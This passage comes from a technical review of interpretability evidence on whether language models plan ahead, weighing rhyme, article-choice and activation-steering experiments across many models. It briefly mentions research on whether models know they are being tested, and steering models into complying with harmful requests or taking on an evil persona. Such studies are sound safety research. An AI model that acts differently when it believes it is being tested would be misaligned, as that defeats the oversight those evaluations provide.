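The third case, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, is not reliable evidence. The main text gives the suppressed token as "2", but the appendix lists "1", which appears earlier in the code and again in the altered version. If the appendix is right, the case breaks the procedure's own rules. The earliest planning feature is also on the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Information moves only forward through the text, so the activation there would be the same for any exercise with this opening and cannot contain a plan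 for this formula.

The labels also have more general weaknesses. The reported suppressions use coefficients between −60 and −100, and the researchers tried a range of values for each group, which gave each group several chances to pass. They don't report suppressing random features equally strongly for comparison, although Hanna and Ameisen found that even setting random features to zero occasionally made Qwen-3 models worse at choosing between "a" and "an". Some features passed although only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was related to the later text.

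The improvisation labels, by contrast, could miss planning, because they rest on early suppressions that had no effect. Each suppression covers one layer and one token, so a plan held at two tokens, as the rhyme appears to be in Gemma-3-27B, could be mislabeled as improvisation.

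## Injection: whether the feature is enough

If researchers inject a feature that was inactive and the model then writes the target word, its later computation must be able to turn the feature into that word. This is a finding about the model, since a random direction would almost never produce one particular word. But without the injection, the model may never form the feature at that point, or may form it and not use it.

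### What a successful injection leaves open

How often a feature decides the ending of a line in ordinary use depends on two quantities:

(how often the model switches the feature on) × (how much removing it then lowers the target's probability)

Injection measures the target's probability after an experimenter has set the feature, perhaps to a strength the model never reaches. It doesn't measure how often the model switches the feature on by itself before a rhyme, or how often the target follows when it does. If the model never switches the feature on by itself, the feature plays no part in its ordinary rhymes, however reliably the injection works.

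A feature can be enough to produce a word without being needed for it. Similarly, a theatre prompter can make an actor say a line by whispering it, even if the actor has learnt the part and would have said it anyway.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give an example of the reverse in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete sentences such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and replaced its representation of France with that of China. The model then gave China's capital and language. It evidently needs to represent the country to name the capital. But representing China isn't enough to produce "Beijing", because the rest of the sentence determines which fact about China the model writes.

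The same study shows that a representation can be present and strongly affect some answers, yet play no part in ordinary writing. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations on the words of the accompanying question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked to name a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in all three cases, and the pattern held across eight passages.

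Someone who tested only the questions might have concluded that the model uses this representation to write Spanish. The same mistake is possible with the "green" injection in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A sharp peak at one token

In another study of small open models, Jacopin tested injection in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The work was published in April 2026, and its main result looked like strong evidence of planning until a correction in July.

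Jacopin again searched for features whose directions resemble the stored directions of words, and kept those whose closest match was a complete English word. This left 287 of about 426,000 features for Gemma. Jacopin then used a pronouncing dictionary to sort the matching words into 35 rhyming groups.

The experiment itself had three steps:

1. Take a prompt for which the model has a natural rhyme, and suppress the features for that rhyme group.
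2. Inject one feature from a different group.
3. Do both at a single token, record the probability that the injected word comes next, and repeat for every token in the prompt.

For one prompt with a natural rhyme in "-out", Jacopin injected "around". The word's probability rose from about 5 in 100 million to just under one half, but only when the injection was at one particular token. Jacopin presented this peak as a replication of the Haiku result, in which the intervention worked only at the line break. According to the correction, the peak is actually at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the model writes the word, and intervening at the line break has no effect in either model.

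A peak in that place requires no plan. Suppose a feature has direction *d* and the experimenter injects it with strength *s* in the last layer. Let *u* be the stored direction of the target word. Apart from a final rescaling, the target's score changes by

*s* × (*d* · *u*) at the token that receives the injection, and by 0 at every other token

where the dot product *d* · *u* is large when the two directions agree. The other tokens are unaffected because no attention layer remains to carry the change to them. The model takes its next word from the scores at the final prompt token, so a sweep across the prompt would find a perfect peak there and nothing anywhere else. If all other scores stayed the same, raising the target's score by about 17 would be enough to take its probability from 5 in 100 million to nearly one half. This is output bias in its plainest form.

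Jacopin's features come close to this extreme case. The "around" feature is in layer 22 of a network with layers 0 to 25, so only three attention layers come after it. Of the 51 words in the twelve largest rhyme groups, 20 have their feature in the final layer and none has one before layer 18. No attention layer follows the final one, so injecting any of those 20 features at an earlier token cannot affect the next word. The sweep therefore could not have found a plan for those words at the line break, even if Gemma had made one.

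Directly biasing the output would not explain the Haiku result, where the intervention worked at the line break but failed right next to the target. However, an effect that peaks next to the output doesn't rule out planning, since a late intervention can also change the output of a model that has a plan.

The wider results also look more like biased output than planning. Jacopin tried 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme group in Gemma, and the injected word's probability peaked at the final token in 95 of them, or 70 per cent. Jacopin notes that this matches the 70 per cent reported for Haiku, but the Haiku figure is the share of lines that ended in the injected word, while Jacopin counted every combination with a peak at the final token, however low. The injected word's probability stayed below one in a million in 98 of the 136 combinations and reached 10 per cent in only nine.

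A larger transcoder, with 2.5 million features, had a separate feature for every rhyme word, but only 16 of 264 combinations reached 10 per cent. According to Jacopin, this is because many of these features add very little to the activation at the output layer. If so, an injection succeeds when its effect on the output is strong enough, as the output-bias explanation predicts.

### Redirecting a model that rhymes unreliably

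In Llama 3.2 1B, injection raised the probability of "that" from about 0.00004 to 0.83, and a later run gave 0.78. Yet Llama rhymes unreliably without injection. Jacopin suggests that it searches for a rhyme but that its 16 layers are too few to keep one, whereas Gemma's 26 are enough. Jacopin treats this as a hypothesis because the two models also differ in training data and other design details.

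A simpler explanation is that the injection supplied the word, so Llama didn't have to find one. An experiment that works this well in a model with little ability to rhyme cannot show that another model rhymes by planning.

Jacopin's protocol also combines injection with suppression, which makes it hard to know what each contributed. On the one prompt where Jacopin compared them, injection alone moved the model's attention about one-thirteenth as much as the two together. Jacopin took this to explain why earlier attempts with injection alone had failed.

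The layers involved suggest a less interesting reason. In the combined run, the largest change was in an attention head in layer 21, whose attention to the final prompt token fell from 32 to 27 per cent. The "around" feature belongs to layer 22. If Jacopin added it from its own layer onwards, as is usual, it could not have affected layer 21, and the change must have come from suppressing a feature for "-out" in layer 16. The model also produces its output at the final prompt token, so this head was attending from that token to itself, not bringing a plan from earlier in the text. In Llama, 36 of the 47 combinations used injection alone, and Jacopin reports the same kind of peak with and without suppression.

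*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) separates the two operations more cleanly, though with fill-in-the-blank sentences and not with verse. Its experiments replace one concept in a model's activations with another and check whether the answer changes to match. With one version of the method, the results across five models were:

| Operation | Trials that promoted the new answer | Clean swaps (a stricter measure) |
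|---|---|---|
| Add the new concept and delete the old one | 28–60% | 16–59% |
| Add the new concept only | 20–58% | 7–55% |
| Delete the old concept only | 4–5% | 1–2% |

When an experimenter swaps one concept for another, adding the new concept causes most of the change in the model's answer. Deleting the old one makes the swap cleaner but rarely produces the new answer by itself. So when a combined intervention makes a model write a new rhyme, the result is mainly evidence that the injected feature was enough, and gives little evidence about whether the model needed the suppressed features.

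Jacopin has withdrawn the claim that only transcoder features can reveal planning. The claim rested on six other methods, none of which ever made the target the most likely next word in Gemma. But four of them also injected transcoder features and differed mainly in how they selected those features. The other two were steering vectors, which failed in all 2,520 trials, and activation patching.

Jacopin also judged the methods by different standards. He counted the six as failures because the target never became the most likely word, but the successful method only had to raise the target's probability. Even the "around" result would have failed the stricter standard. Other groups' results contradict the claim too. Maar and colleagues redirected rhymes with steering vectors, and Ma and Rui did so by patching the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

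### Replacing a word that the model had already represented

"Around" played no part in Gemma's ordinary run. Gurnee and colleagues instead started with a word they could already read in the model's activations and replaced it with another.

They found the word with the Jacobian lens, a method that assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary at every layer. It starts from the average

J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at token *t′*) / ∂(activation at token *t*), for *t′* at or after *t*

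The derivative measures how much a tiny change at one token alters the model's final activation at that token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts and combine the result with each token's stored direction. The resulting direction for "light" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "light", either immediately or later.

To exchange two words, they measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains and trade the amounts. If *a* is the amount of "fight" and *b* the amount of "light", then

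new activation = old activation + (*b* − *a*) × "fight" direction + (*a* − *b*) × "light" direction

In this procedure, the model's own activity sets the strength of the intervention. If "fight" had been no more active than "light", the swap would have changed nothing. A successful swap is therefore some evidence that the model was using the original word, as well as evidence that it can use the new one.

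Other results from the study support this reading. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the answer that matched the new concept. The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present. Of the 48 swaps between countries, 42 succeeded, while none of the swaps between number words did.

The verse example is a single couplet. Its first line is "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" at every token, the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

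Both endings rhyme with "night", so a change in the required rhyme doesn't explain the result. The new last word is weak evidence of planning, because the lens direction for "light" promotes "light" by construction, and the swap was still active when the model wrote it. "Morning" is better evidence, because if the swap had only made "light" more likely, "coming" would have stayed more likely than "morning". But topic bias could still explain "morning", since mornings and light are closely associated.

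Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the model represents the couplet's coming rhyme and then works out which word would most naturally precede it (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Elsewhere in the commentary, Nanda discusses experiments on whether models know they are being tested, and warns that steering may simply make a model say or avoid a particular token, which then influences everything it writes afterwards. The warning applies to the couplet too. If the swap favoured "morning" through association, "light" would be an easy next word with or without a plan.

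Gurnee and colleagues tested for a similar problem in factual questions. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and replacing its internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap might be changing the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If swaps of the unspoken concept were changing the answer directly, they should have taken effect at the same depth as the answer swaps, but they took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent.

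This control may not carry over to every model. Nanda's group replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken concept.

Researchers could make the same comparison with the couplet by swapping "fight" for "light" in one run and "coming" for "morning" in another, layer by layer, and recording which word the model writes after "the". If the swap of the rhyme words took effect in earlier layers than the other swap, the model would appear to derive "morning" from "light". If both took effect in the same layers, the direction for "light" might include some of the direction for "morning".

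A further experiment shows that an injected word does not always bias the output at every point. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. They then injected the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" when its reply reached the answer, and not before.

An injected word can thus stay in the activations of earlier tokens without appearing in the text until something triggers the model to output it. The need for a rhyme at the end of a line of verse could trigger it in the same way. The word would then appear in the right place, several words after the injection, without having influenced any of the words in between.

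## Blocking the direct route from feature to word

It is often hard to tell whether an earlier word in a line of verse prepares for the last one. The choice between "a" and "an" is easier to check, because it depends only on the first sound of the next word. If a model reliably writes "an" before nouns that need it, something in the model must already reflect the noun. Because only the article has to change, researchers can also test how a feature for the noun affects it.

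### Direct and indirect effects

A feature for "accountant" could raise the score of "an" in two ways. It has a direct effect if its own direction resembles the stored direction for "an", and an indirect effect if it activates other features that raise "an". Apart from the final rescaling, changing the feature shifts the gap between the scores of "an" and "a" by the sum of two parts:

direct: (new strength − old strength) × direction · (*u*_an − *u*_a)

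indirect: the same product for every other feature whose strength changes as a result, added together

Here *u*_an and *u*_a are the stored directions of the two articles.

The simplest form of output bias is a direct effect. "Accountant" follows "an" so often that training might have made the directions for the two words overlap. If another part of the model raised the scores of "a" and "an" equally wherever an article is due, the overlap would make "an" score higher, and the model would need no separate step to work out which article the noun takes.

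Researchers can test for a direct effect by changing the feature while holding all other features at their usual strengths. This removes indirect effects, so any effect that remains is direct. The test is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. A feature that raised "an" purely by overlap would still meet that definition, because it would help cause both the noun and the word before it.

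### Which models write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The intended noun takes "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. Each prompt began with a completed example because the models didn't predict an article next without one.

A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, and the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always did. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote "an" in some of the cases that required it. Of the five models whose features the researchers studied, only the one with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of those cases.

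When the researchers supplied the correct article, the larger models wrote the intended noun more than 80 per cent of the time and the smaller ones did moderately well, so most of the failures were not due to an inability to produce the nouns. The scoring may still be too harsh. "A bookkeeper" is a good answer to the question about financial records, so a model that writes "a" there might be preparing correctly for a different noun.

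The researchers then looked for features that were active on the word "is" and represented the intended noun. A feature qualified if it promoted the noun or its opening letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

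Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely only when that article was "an". Increasing them fivefold made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to predict it, with slightly larger gains in the larger models, and had almost no effect where the correct article was "a". Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features brought no improvement.

"A" is the more common article, so a model can usually write it without using information about the noun. A noun feature matters mainly when the model has to write "an" instead. The experiment therefore gives evidence that the model prepares for nouns that take "an", but little evidence that it does so for the three-quarters that take "a".

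The 4B and 8B models had noticeably fewer noun features active when they missed "an" than when they wrote it, while the 14B model had many in both cases. The fivefold increase corrected many of the smaller models' errors, so they evidently can use the noun to choose the article but often don't represent the noun strongly enough. The comparison of feature activity is useful because it involved no intervention, but it has the same weakness as the scoring, since a model on course to write "bookkeeper" would also have few "accountant" features active.

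### Holding the other features fixed

For the freezing test, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions but held all the model's other features at their original strengths. The noun features could then affect the article only through their own directions. Zeroing them did much less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

The noun features' direct effect on "an" therefore cannot explain the original results. Topic bias can't readily explain them either, because neither "a" nor "an" has a topic. The noun features must work largely through later steps. Hanna and Ameisen identify these steps as "say 'a'" and "say 'an'" features, which appear between the noun features and the article in their attribution graphs. The freezing test blocks every other feature at once, so it doesn't confirm that these particular features are responsible.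 Suppressing only the "say 'an'" features while raising the noun features would be a more specific test.

A much higher success rate can be weaker evidence if the experiment lacks such a control. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, first found a direction that separates tokens starting with a vowel sound from all others. They also trained a linear map from the activation just before an article to the model's final activation at the article, which the model uses to predict the next word. In late layers, the map's five best guesses included that word about 90 per cent of the time, though Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it.

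They then used the map in reverse to carry the vowel-sound direction back to the point where the model chooses the article. When they set the activation's component along this direction to its average for the other article, the choice reversed in 84 to 90 per cent of cases in three small models and in 86 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

But the steering worked only in the last few layers. In the 70B model, the 86 per cent figure comes from layer 78 of 80, and the effect emerged later than the forecast of the noun. The model may already have selected an article by then, and the direction could contain only the difference between "an" and "a", which would make the effect direct. Kim and Lee didn't hold later components fixed, so their flip rates can't rule this out.

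Hanna and Ameisen ran another experiment with freezing, on Chinese measure words. These go between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one is right. They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then suppressed the noun features of one sentence and injected those of another. The measure word changed to match the injected noun in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Injecting another noun's features is a better control than using random features, because the measure word has to match a particular noun.

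With the other features frozen, the effects were about half as large, so the direct route matters more here than it does for "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The measure word for cattle, for example, means "head". Topic bias could therefore explain some of these changes, unlike those for the English articles.

### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

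The freezing result does not rule out another objection, that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit several tokens long. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a word, with no preparation for a separate noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task. The model reads a short story, such as one in which there were two cats and one went away, and must continue "Now, there" with "is" if one is left and "are" otherwise. They argue that nobody would expect a model to store "is 1 dog left" as a phrase. The models behaved much as they had with articles. All of them could write "are", but the two smallest failed on "is" and the 4B model did slightly worse than chance. The 8B and 14B models were always right. Zeroing features for the coming number made "is" less likely, and increasing them made it more likely.

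The reply is only partly convincing. Because "is" and "1" are adjacent, the model could have learnt that they often occur together without storing the whole phrase. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) tested such pairings in German, where the article depends on the noun's gender. A baseline that chose the article most often seen before the noun did about as well as a neural network when the two were adjacent, but fell to chance when other words came between them. A version of the English task that led to "there is only 1" would separate "is" from "1". Freezing was also less decisive for "is" and "are" than for the articles, so the task that best answers the stored-phrase objection provides weaker evidence against output bias.

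One result from Hanna and Ameisen answers the objection more directly. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". A model that had stored "an accountant" as a unit should rarely produce such phrases.

Kim and Lee also tested nouns that could not be part of any stored phrase. They made up 500 tokens whose vectors were statistically similar to those of real words but matched none of them, and asked models to translate a Chinese sentence containing one. As they added more of the vowel-sound direction to the token's vector, the models switched from "a" to "an". The direction tracks sound and not just spelling, since it correctly classified 129 of 132 words whose first letter suggests the wrong article, such as "hour" and "university".

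This shows that models can apply a general rule to a noun they have never seen. But the made-up noun was already in the prompt, so the models didn't have to work out what it would be. That may be why models with one to three billion parameters succeeded here, while Qwen-3 models of similar size always wrote "a" when given only a description.

Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task gives little evidence for either planning or biased output. The models had to choose "el" or "la" for 411 nouns, and none wrote "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it. Changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The active ones responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

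### The noun without its article

In another experiment, reported in an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen raised the noun features from the article task while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

The researchers take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote the articles directly. It also counts against the stored-phrase objection, because a feature for the whole phrase should promote the article as well as the noun.

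The result also limits the case for planning. In the article task, the prompt and its completed example had already established that an article and a noun would follow, so the noun feature only had to help choose between two forms of the article. In the stories, the model would have had to create a place for the noun itself, and the feature seldom led it to do this by writing an article. A feature can therefore take part in backward planning in one context and do little more than bias the output in another.

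The count may exaggerate the failure because it includes only nouns that come directly after "a" or "an". It would treat "the owl", "her owl" and "an old owl" as failures, even though each is good English.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same kind of preparation from further away. They chose ten pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", with one noun taking "an" and the other "a", and steered each pair in both directions, for 20 cases. They made the steering vectors as they had for rhymes, but from 13 questions that strongly suggest each noun, and tested them on the same 23 models (1 to 32 billion parameters).

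They considered placing the vector at the last word before the question mark, at the question mark itself or at the line break after it. For each model, they reported results from the position and layer that worked best. The best position was usually the last word, though for some Llama and Qwen models it was the question mark. All three positions are several tokens before the article, so the vector can affect the article only if attention carries information forward.

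Steering made the target noun more common and shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models. When the researchers steered questions about an elephant towards "whale", "an" became rarer and "a" more common. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the models wrote the target much less often than when a question asked for it. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer.

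These results come from many more models than Hanna and Ameisen's, but they are weaker evidence of planning. A vector made from questions about elephants and whales contains whatever distinguishes those questions, including information about trunks and oceans. Adding it at the end of a question may have much the same effect as asking about a different animal, which would change the article whether or not the model plans. Maar and colleagues also counted articles across all answers without checking that each article came with the target noun.

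Maar and colleagues' smallest models shifted between "a" and "an", even though Qwen-3 models of similar size never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. The tasks differed in difficulty. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and their prompts began with one example of each article ("a bicycle" and "an airplane"). Hanna and Ameisen's prompts had a single example, which usually contained "a". The model size at which this kind of preparation appears therefore seems to depend partly on the prompt.

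Maar and colleagues also ran a small test of "is" and "are" on Gemma-3-27B. The questions had the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". Half the questions had the answer 1 and half had the answer 3. Without steering, the model was almost always right. Steering at the question mark gave these results:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb matched the new answer | Number matched the new answer |
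|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

The researchers emphasise the second row. To test whether the number changed only because the model had already written "is", they added "is" to unsteered prompts. The model never continued with "1", so the vector must have affected the number by some route other than the verb.

That doesn't show that the number determined the verb, since the vector could have changed each separately. The first row suggests that this happens. The verb became "are" in more than half the cases, but the model never went on to write "3". If the verb had changed because the model was now planning to write "3", the model should have written it at least sometimes.

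### Preparing for a word one step ahead

Of these experiments, the freezing test on "a" and "an" gives the best evidence of a mechanism that prepares for a later word. The test starts from features that the model activated itself, and the choice of article can be right or wrong and isn't tied to a topic. The effect also mostly disappears when the other features are held fixed.

But the mechanism needs to look only one word past the article, and ordinary training rewards that directly. If an article is due, the best prediction is

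p("an") = the total probability of all next words that begin with a vowel sound

A model can estimate this total without settling on one word. For a person who handles financial records, "accountant" and "auditor" both take "an", while "bookkeeper" takes "a". The model only has to weigh the first two words together against the third, and it can choose between "accountant" and "auditor" after writing the article.

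A couplet that builds up to "rabbit" requires more, because the model has to carry the word, or something that stands for it, across most of a line and choose several words to suit it, without a grammatical rule to determine which ones do. Success with articles doesn't guarantee this ability. Qwen-3 14B handled "an" well but showed little backward planning in couplets. Ustaomeroglu et al. (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that their predictions draw most on recent computations.

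## Unnatural activations, and transplants from real runs

Most of the interventions so far gave the model activations it had not computed itself. Researchers set features to minus ten times their strength, multiplied them by five, or added averaged directions. A critic can object that no text would produce such activations. If so, the altered line shows how the network responds to a disturbance, which may have little to do with how it normally writes a couplet.

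### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this objection. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can be listed one by one, and each produces a single activation at a given token and layer. The possible values of an activation form a continuum, in which the values that prompts produce are scattered points. Adding a direction to one of these points almost never lands on another:

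P(steered activation = an activation that some prompt produces) = 0

The result holds for random directions and for steering vectors made by subtracting averages. Even if someone chooses a direction so that the steered activation matches another prompt's at one token, the two runs will almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof assumes that the MLP layers use a smooth activation function such as GELU or tanh, that the model was trained from random weights for a finite number of steps, and that the vector is added at every token. The couplet experiments usually changed only one token, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although the counting argument suggests the same conclusion.

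More important, the theorem concerns only whether a steered activation exactly equals one that a prompt produces. Adding a billionth of a steering vector would also produce an activation that no prompt produces, and nobody would expect so small a change to matter. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one, and their proof does not cover models that store rounded numbers.

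Their experiments give some idea of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They steered three small models towards answering harmful requests or adopting an evil persona, then searched token by token for a prompt that produced the same activations. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When they instead chose the token whose activations were closest at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it normally.

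They also tried to reproduce the effect of steering by showing a Llama model examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they were with no examples. So similar behaviour can come from quite different internal states.

None of this refutes the altered-input explanation. An intervention can act like a different first line without producing identical activations, as long as the later computation responds as it would to that line.

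### A larger input or a different route

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine when unnatural activations undermine a claim about how a model works. They mention the large feature multipliers used by Lindsey and colleagues as a possible example. Unnatural activations are harmless if they don't affect later layers, or if later layers process them through the usual mechanism. For instance, if a layer's output depends only on whether a number is positive, making that number ten times larger changes nothing. Unnatural activations are harmful, or "pernicious", if they switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can change the output.

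Their small worked example contains both cases. A network receives four numbers and passes them to three units, and it answers "A" if the units' total is positive. One unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and is zero on every natural example. The natural examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average of B from the average of A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Added to either B example, it makes the network answer "A":

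- (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit rises to 0.5 and the other two stay at zero.
- (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The silent unit stays at zero, and a unit that natural A examples also use rises to 0.25.

The answer is the same both times, but only the second result is evidence of how the network normally recognises A. A steering vector can therefore be harmful on some inputs and not on others, and the output alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

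This concern goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied a form of patching that replaces only one direction, *v*, of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that

*v* = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

The disconnected direction has different values on the two prompts but does not affect any later layer. The dormant direction can change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so the model uses neither direction to tell them apart. Patching along *v* shifts the dormant direction by half the difference in the disconnected one, which changes the output as if the model normally used *v*. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the answer when the model completes a sentence about Mary and John.

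Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

That dispute mainly concerns directions that researchers optimise to change the output. Ordinary features and averaged steering vectors are not optimised for this, which removes one reason to expect an illusion. This concern applies more to the swap of "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the Jacobian lens defines its directions by their effect on what the model writes.

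One proposed safeguard is to limit the strength of steering. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, steer as strongly as they can while keeping the activation within a boundary that contains 95 per cent of natural examples of the target behaviour. This makes the text more coherent, but an activation's closeness to natural ones is a poor guide to the mechanism that produces the text.

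Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had relied on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", successful interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to the nearest natural activation than genuine ones. The distance measure that Vogels and colleagues use gave mixed results, and in Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than chance.

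Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They kept each neuron in those layers within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect survived. In the unmodified models, none of the successful transplants of whole activations depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of the successful cases did.

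That is a fair reply to the simplest form of the objection, but the same test missed nearly all the planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The tasks also involved only a single next word. For verse, researchers could inject "green" again while holding later neurons to the ranges they take in ordinary couplets that end in "green". If the line still ended in "green", the cause could not be a pathway that needs out-of-range neurons.

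### Transplanting activations between couplets

Activation patching removes part of the problem because the inserted activations come from a run on real text. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend it as a reference for other methods, since replacing a whole activation requires no training and transfers only what the network computed there. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review. Replacing the last activation before the output with the one from a second review moves the answer exactly as far as switching to that review. A single direction trained to change the answer moves it three times as far, and they attribute most such excesses to the training objective.

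Ma and Rui applied whole-activation patching to couplets in 14 models. They used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word: "doom" or "dread", "bliss" or "joy", "dark" or "night", "grief" or "pain", and "fright" or "fear". Each prompt also contained the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". After each transplant, they let the model finish the line and counted how often it rhymed with the other word in the pair. They took 20 samples per pair, so each rhyme rate is based on 100 lines.

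The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a transplant changes the required sound far more than it changes the topic. Topic bias therefore can't easily explain a change in rhyme.

When Ma and Rui replaced the activations of all layers at one position, the new rhyme appeared at these rates:

| Model | Transplant at the last word of the first line | Transplant at the line break |
|---|---|---|
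| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 7 per cent rates probably reflect lines that happened to end in the other rhyme. One of them is from the smallest Qwen3 model, which hardly responded even to a transplant at the last word.

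When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B peaked at 63 per cent, in layer 33. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because the rate at that layer varied from 40 to 90 per cent across the five pairs. In every other model, the upper end of the interval at the line break was 21 per cent or less, so even this small number of pairs is enough to show that Gemma-3-27B differs from the others.

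As controls, Ma and Rui also replaced the activation at the last word in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. The new rhyme almost never appeared, whereas real transplants for "fright" and "fear" produced it at peak rates of 90 and 96 per cent. So disturbing the model is not enough to produce a particular rhyme. But they ran these controls only at the last word, and the case for planning depends on results at the line break.

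### A transplanted last word is a different first line

The high rates in the middle column cannot show that the model plans. Replacing the last word's activations in every layer is nearly the same as changing "fright" to "fear" in the text, which would change the rhyme whether or not the model plans. Information moves only forward, so later tokens receive almost exactly what they would have received from the other prompt, although the first layer still has access to the original word.

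Replacing a single early layer has much the same effect. Ma and Rui print five successful examples, four of them from layers 0 to 2, where the model has barely begun to process the word. With "dark" replaced by "night" in layer 0, the second line became "and then she saw a strange and eerie light", the kind of line one would expect if the prompt had said "night".

Many models may look up the rhyme sound only when they need it. In the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse activate partway through the second line. These features direct the model's attention to the source of the rhyme, which activates features for the required sound, and those lead to the final word.

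Maar and colleagues describe something similar in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the first line's last word and to the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near its end. The researchers steered the line break, recorded the two heads' outputs and inserted them into unsteered runs. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. For example, after a line ending in "brick", the model's preferred continuation of "And stood for years, enduring" changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

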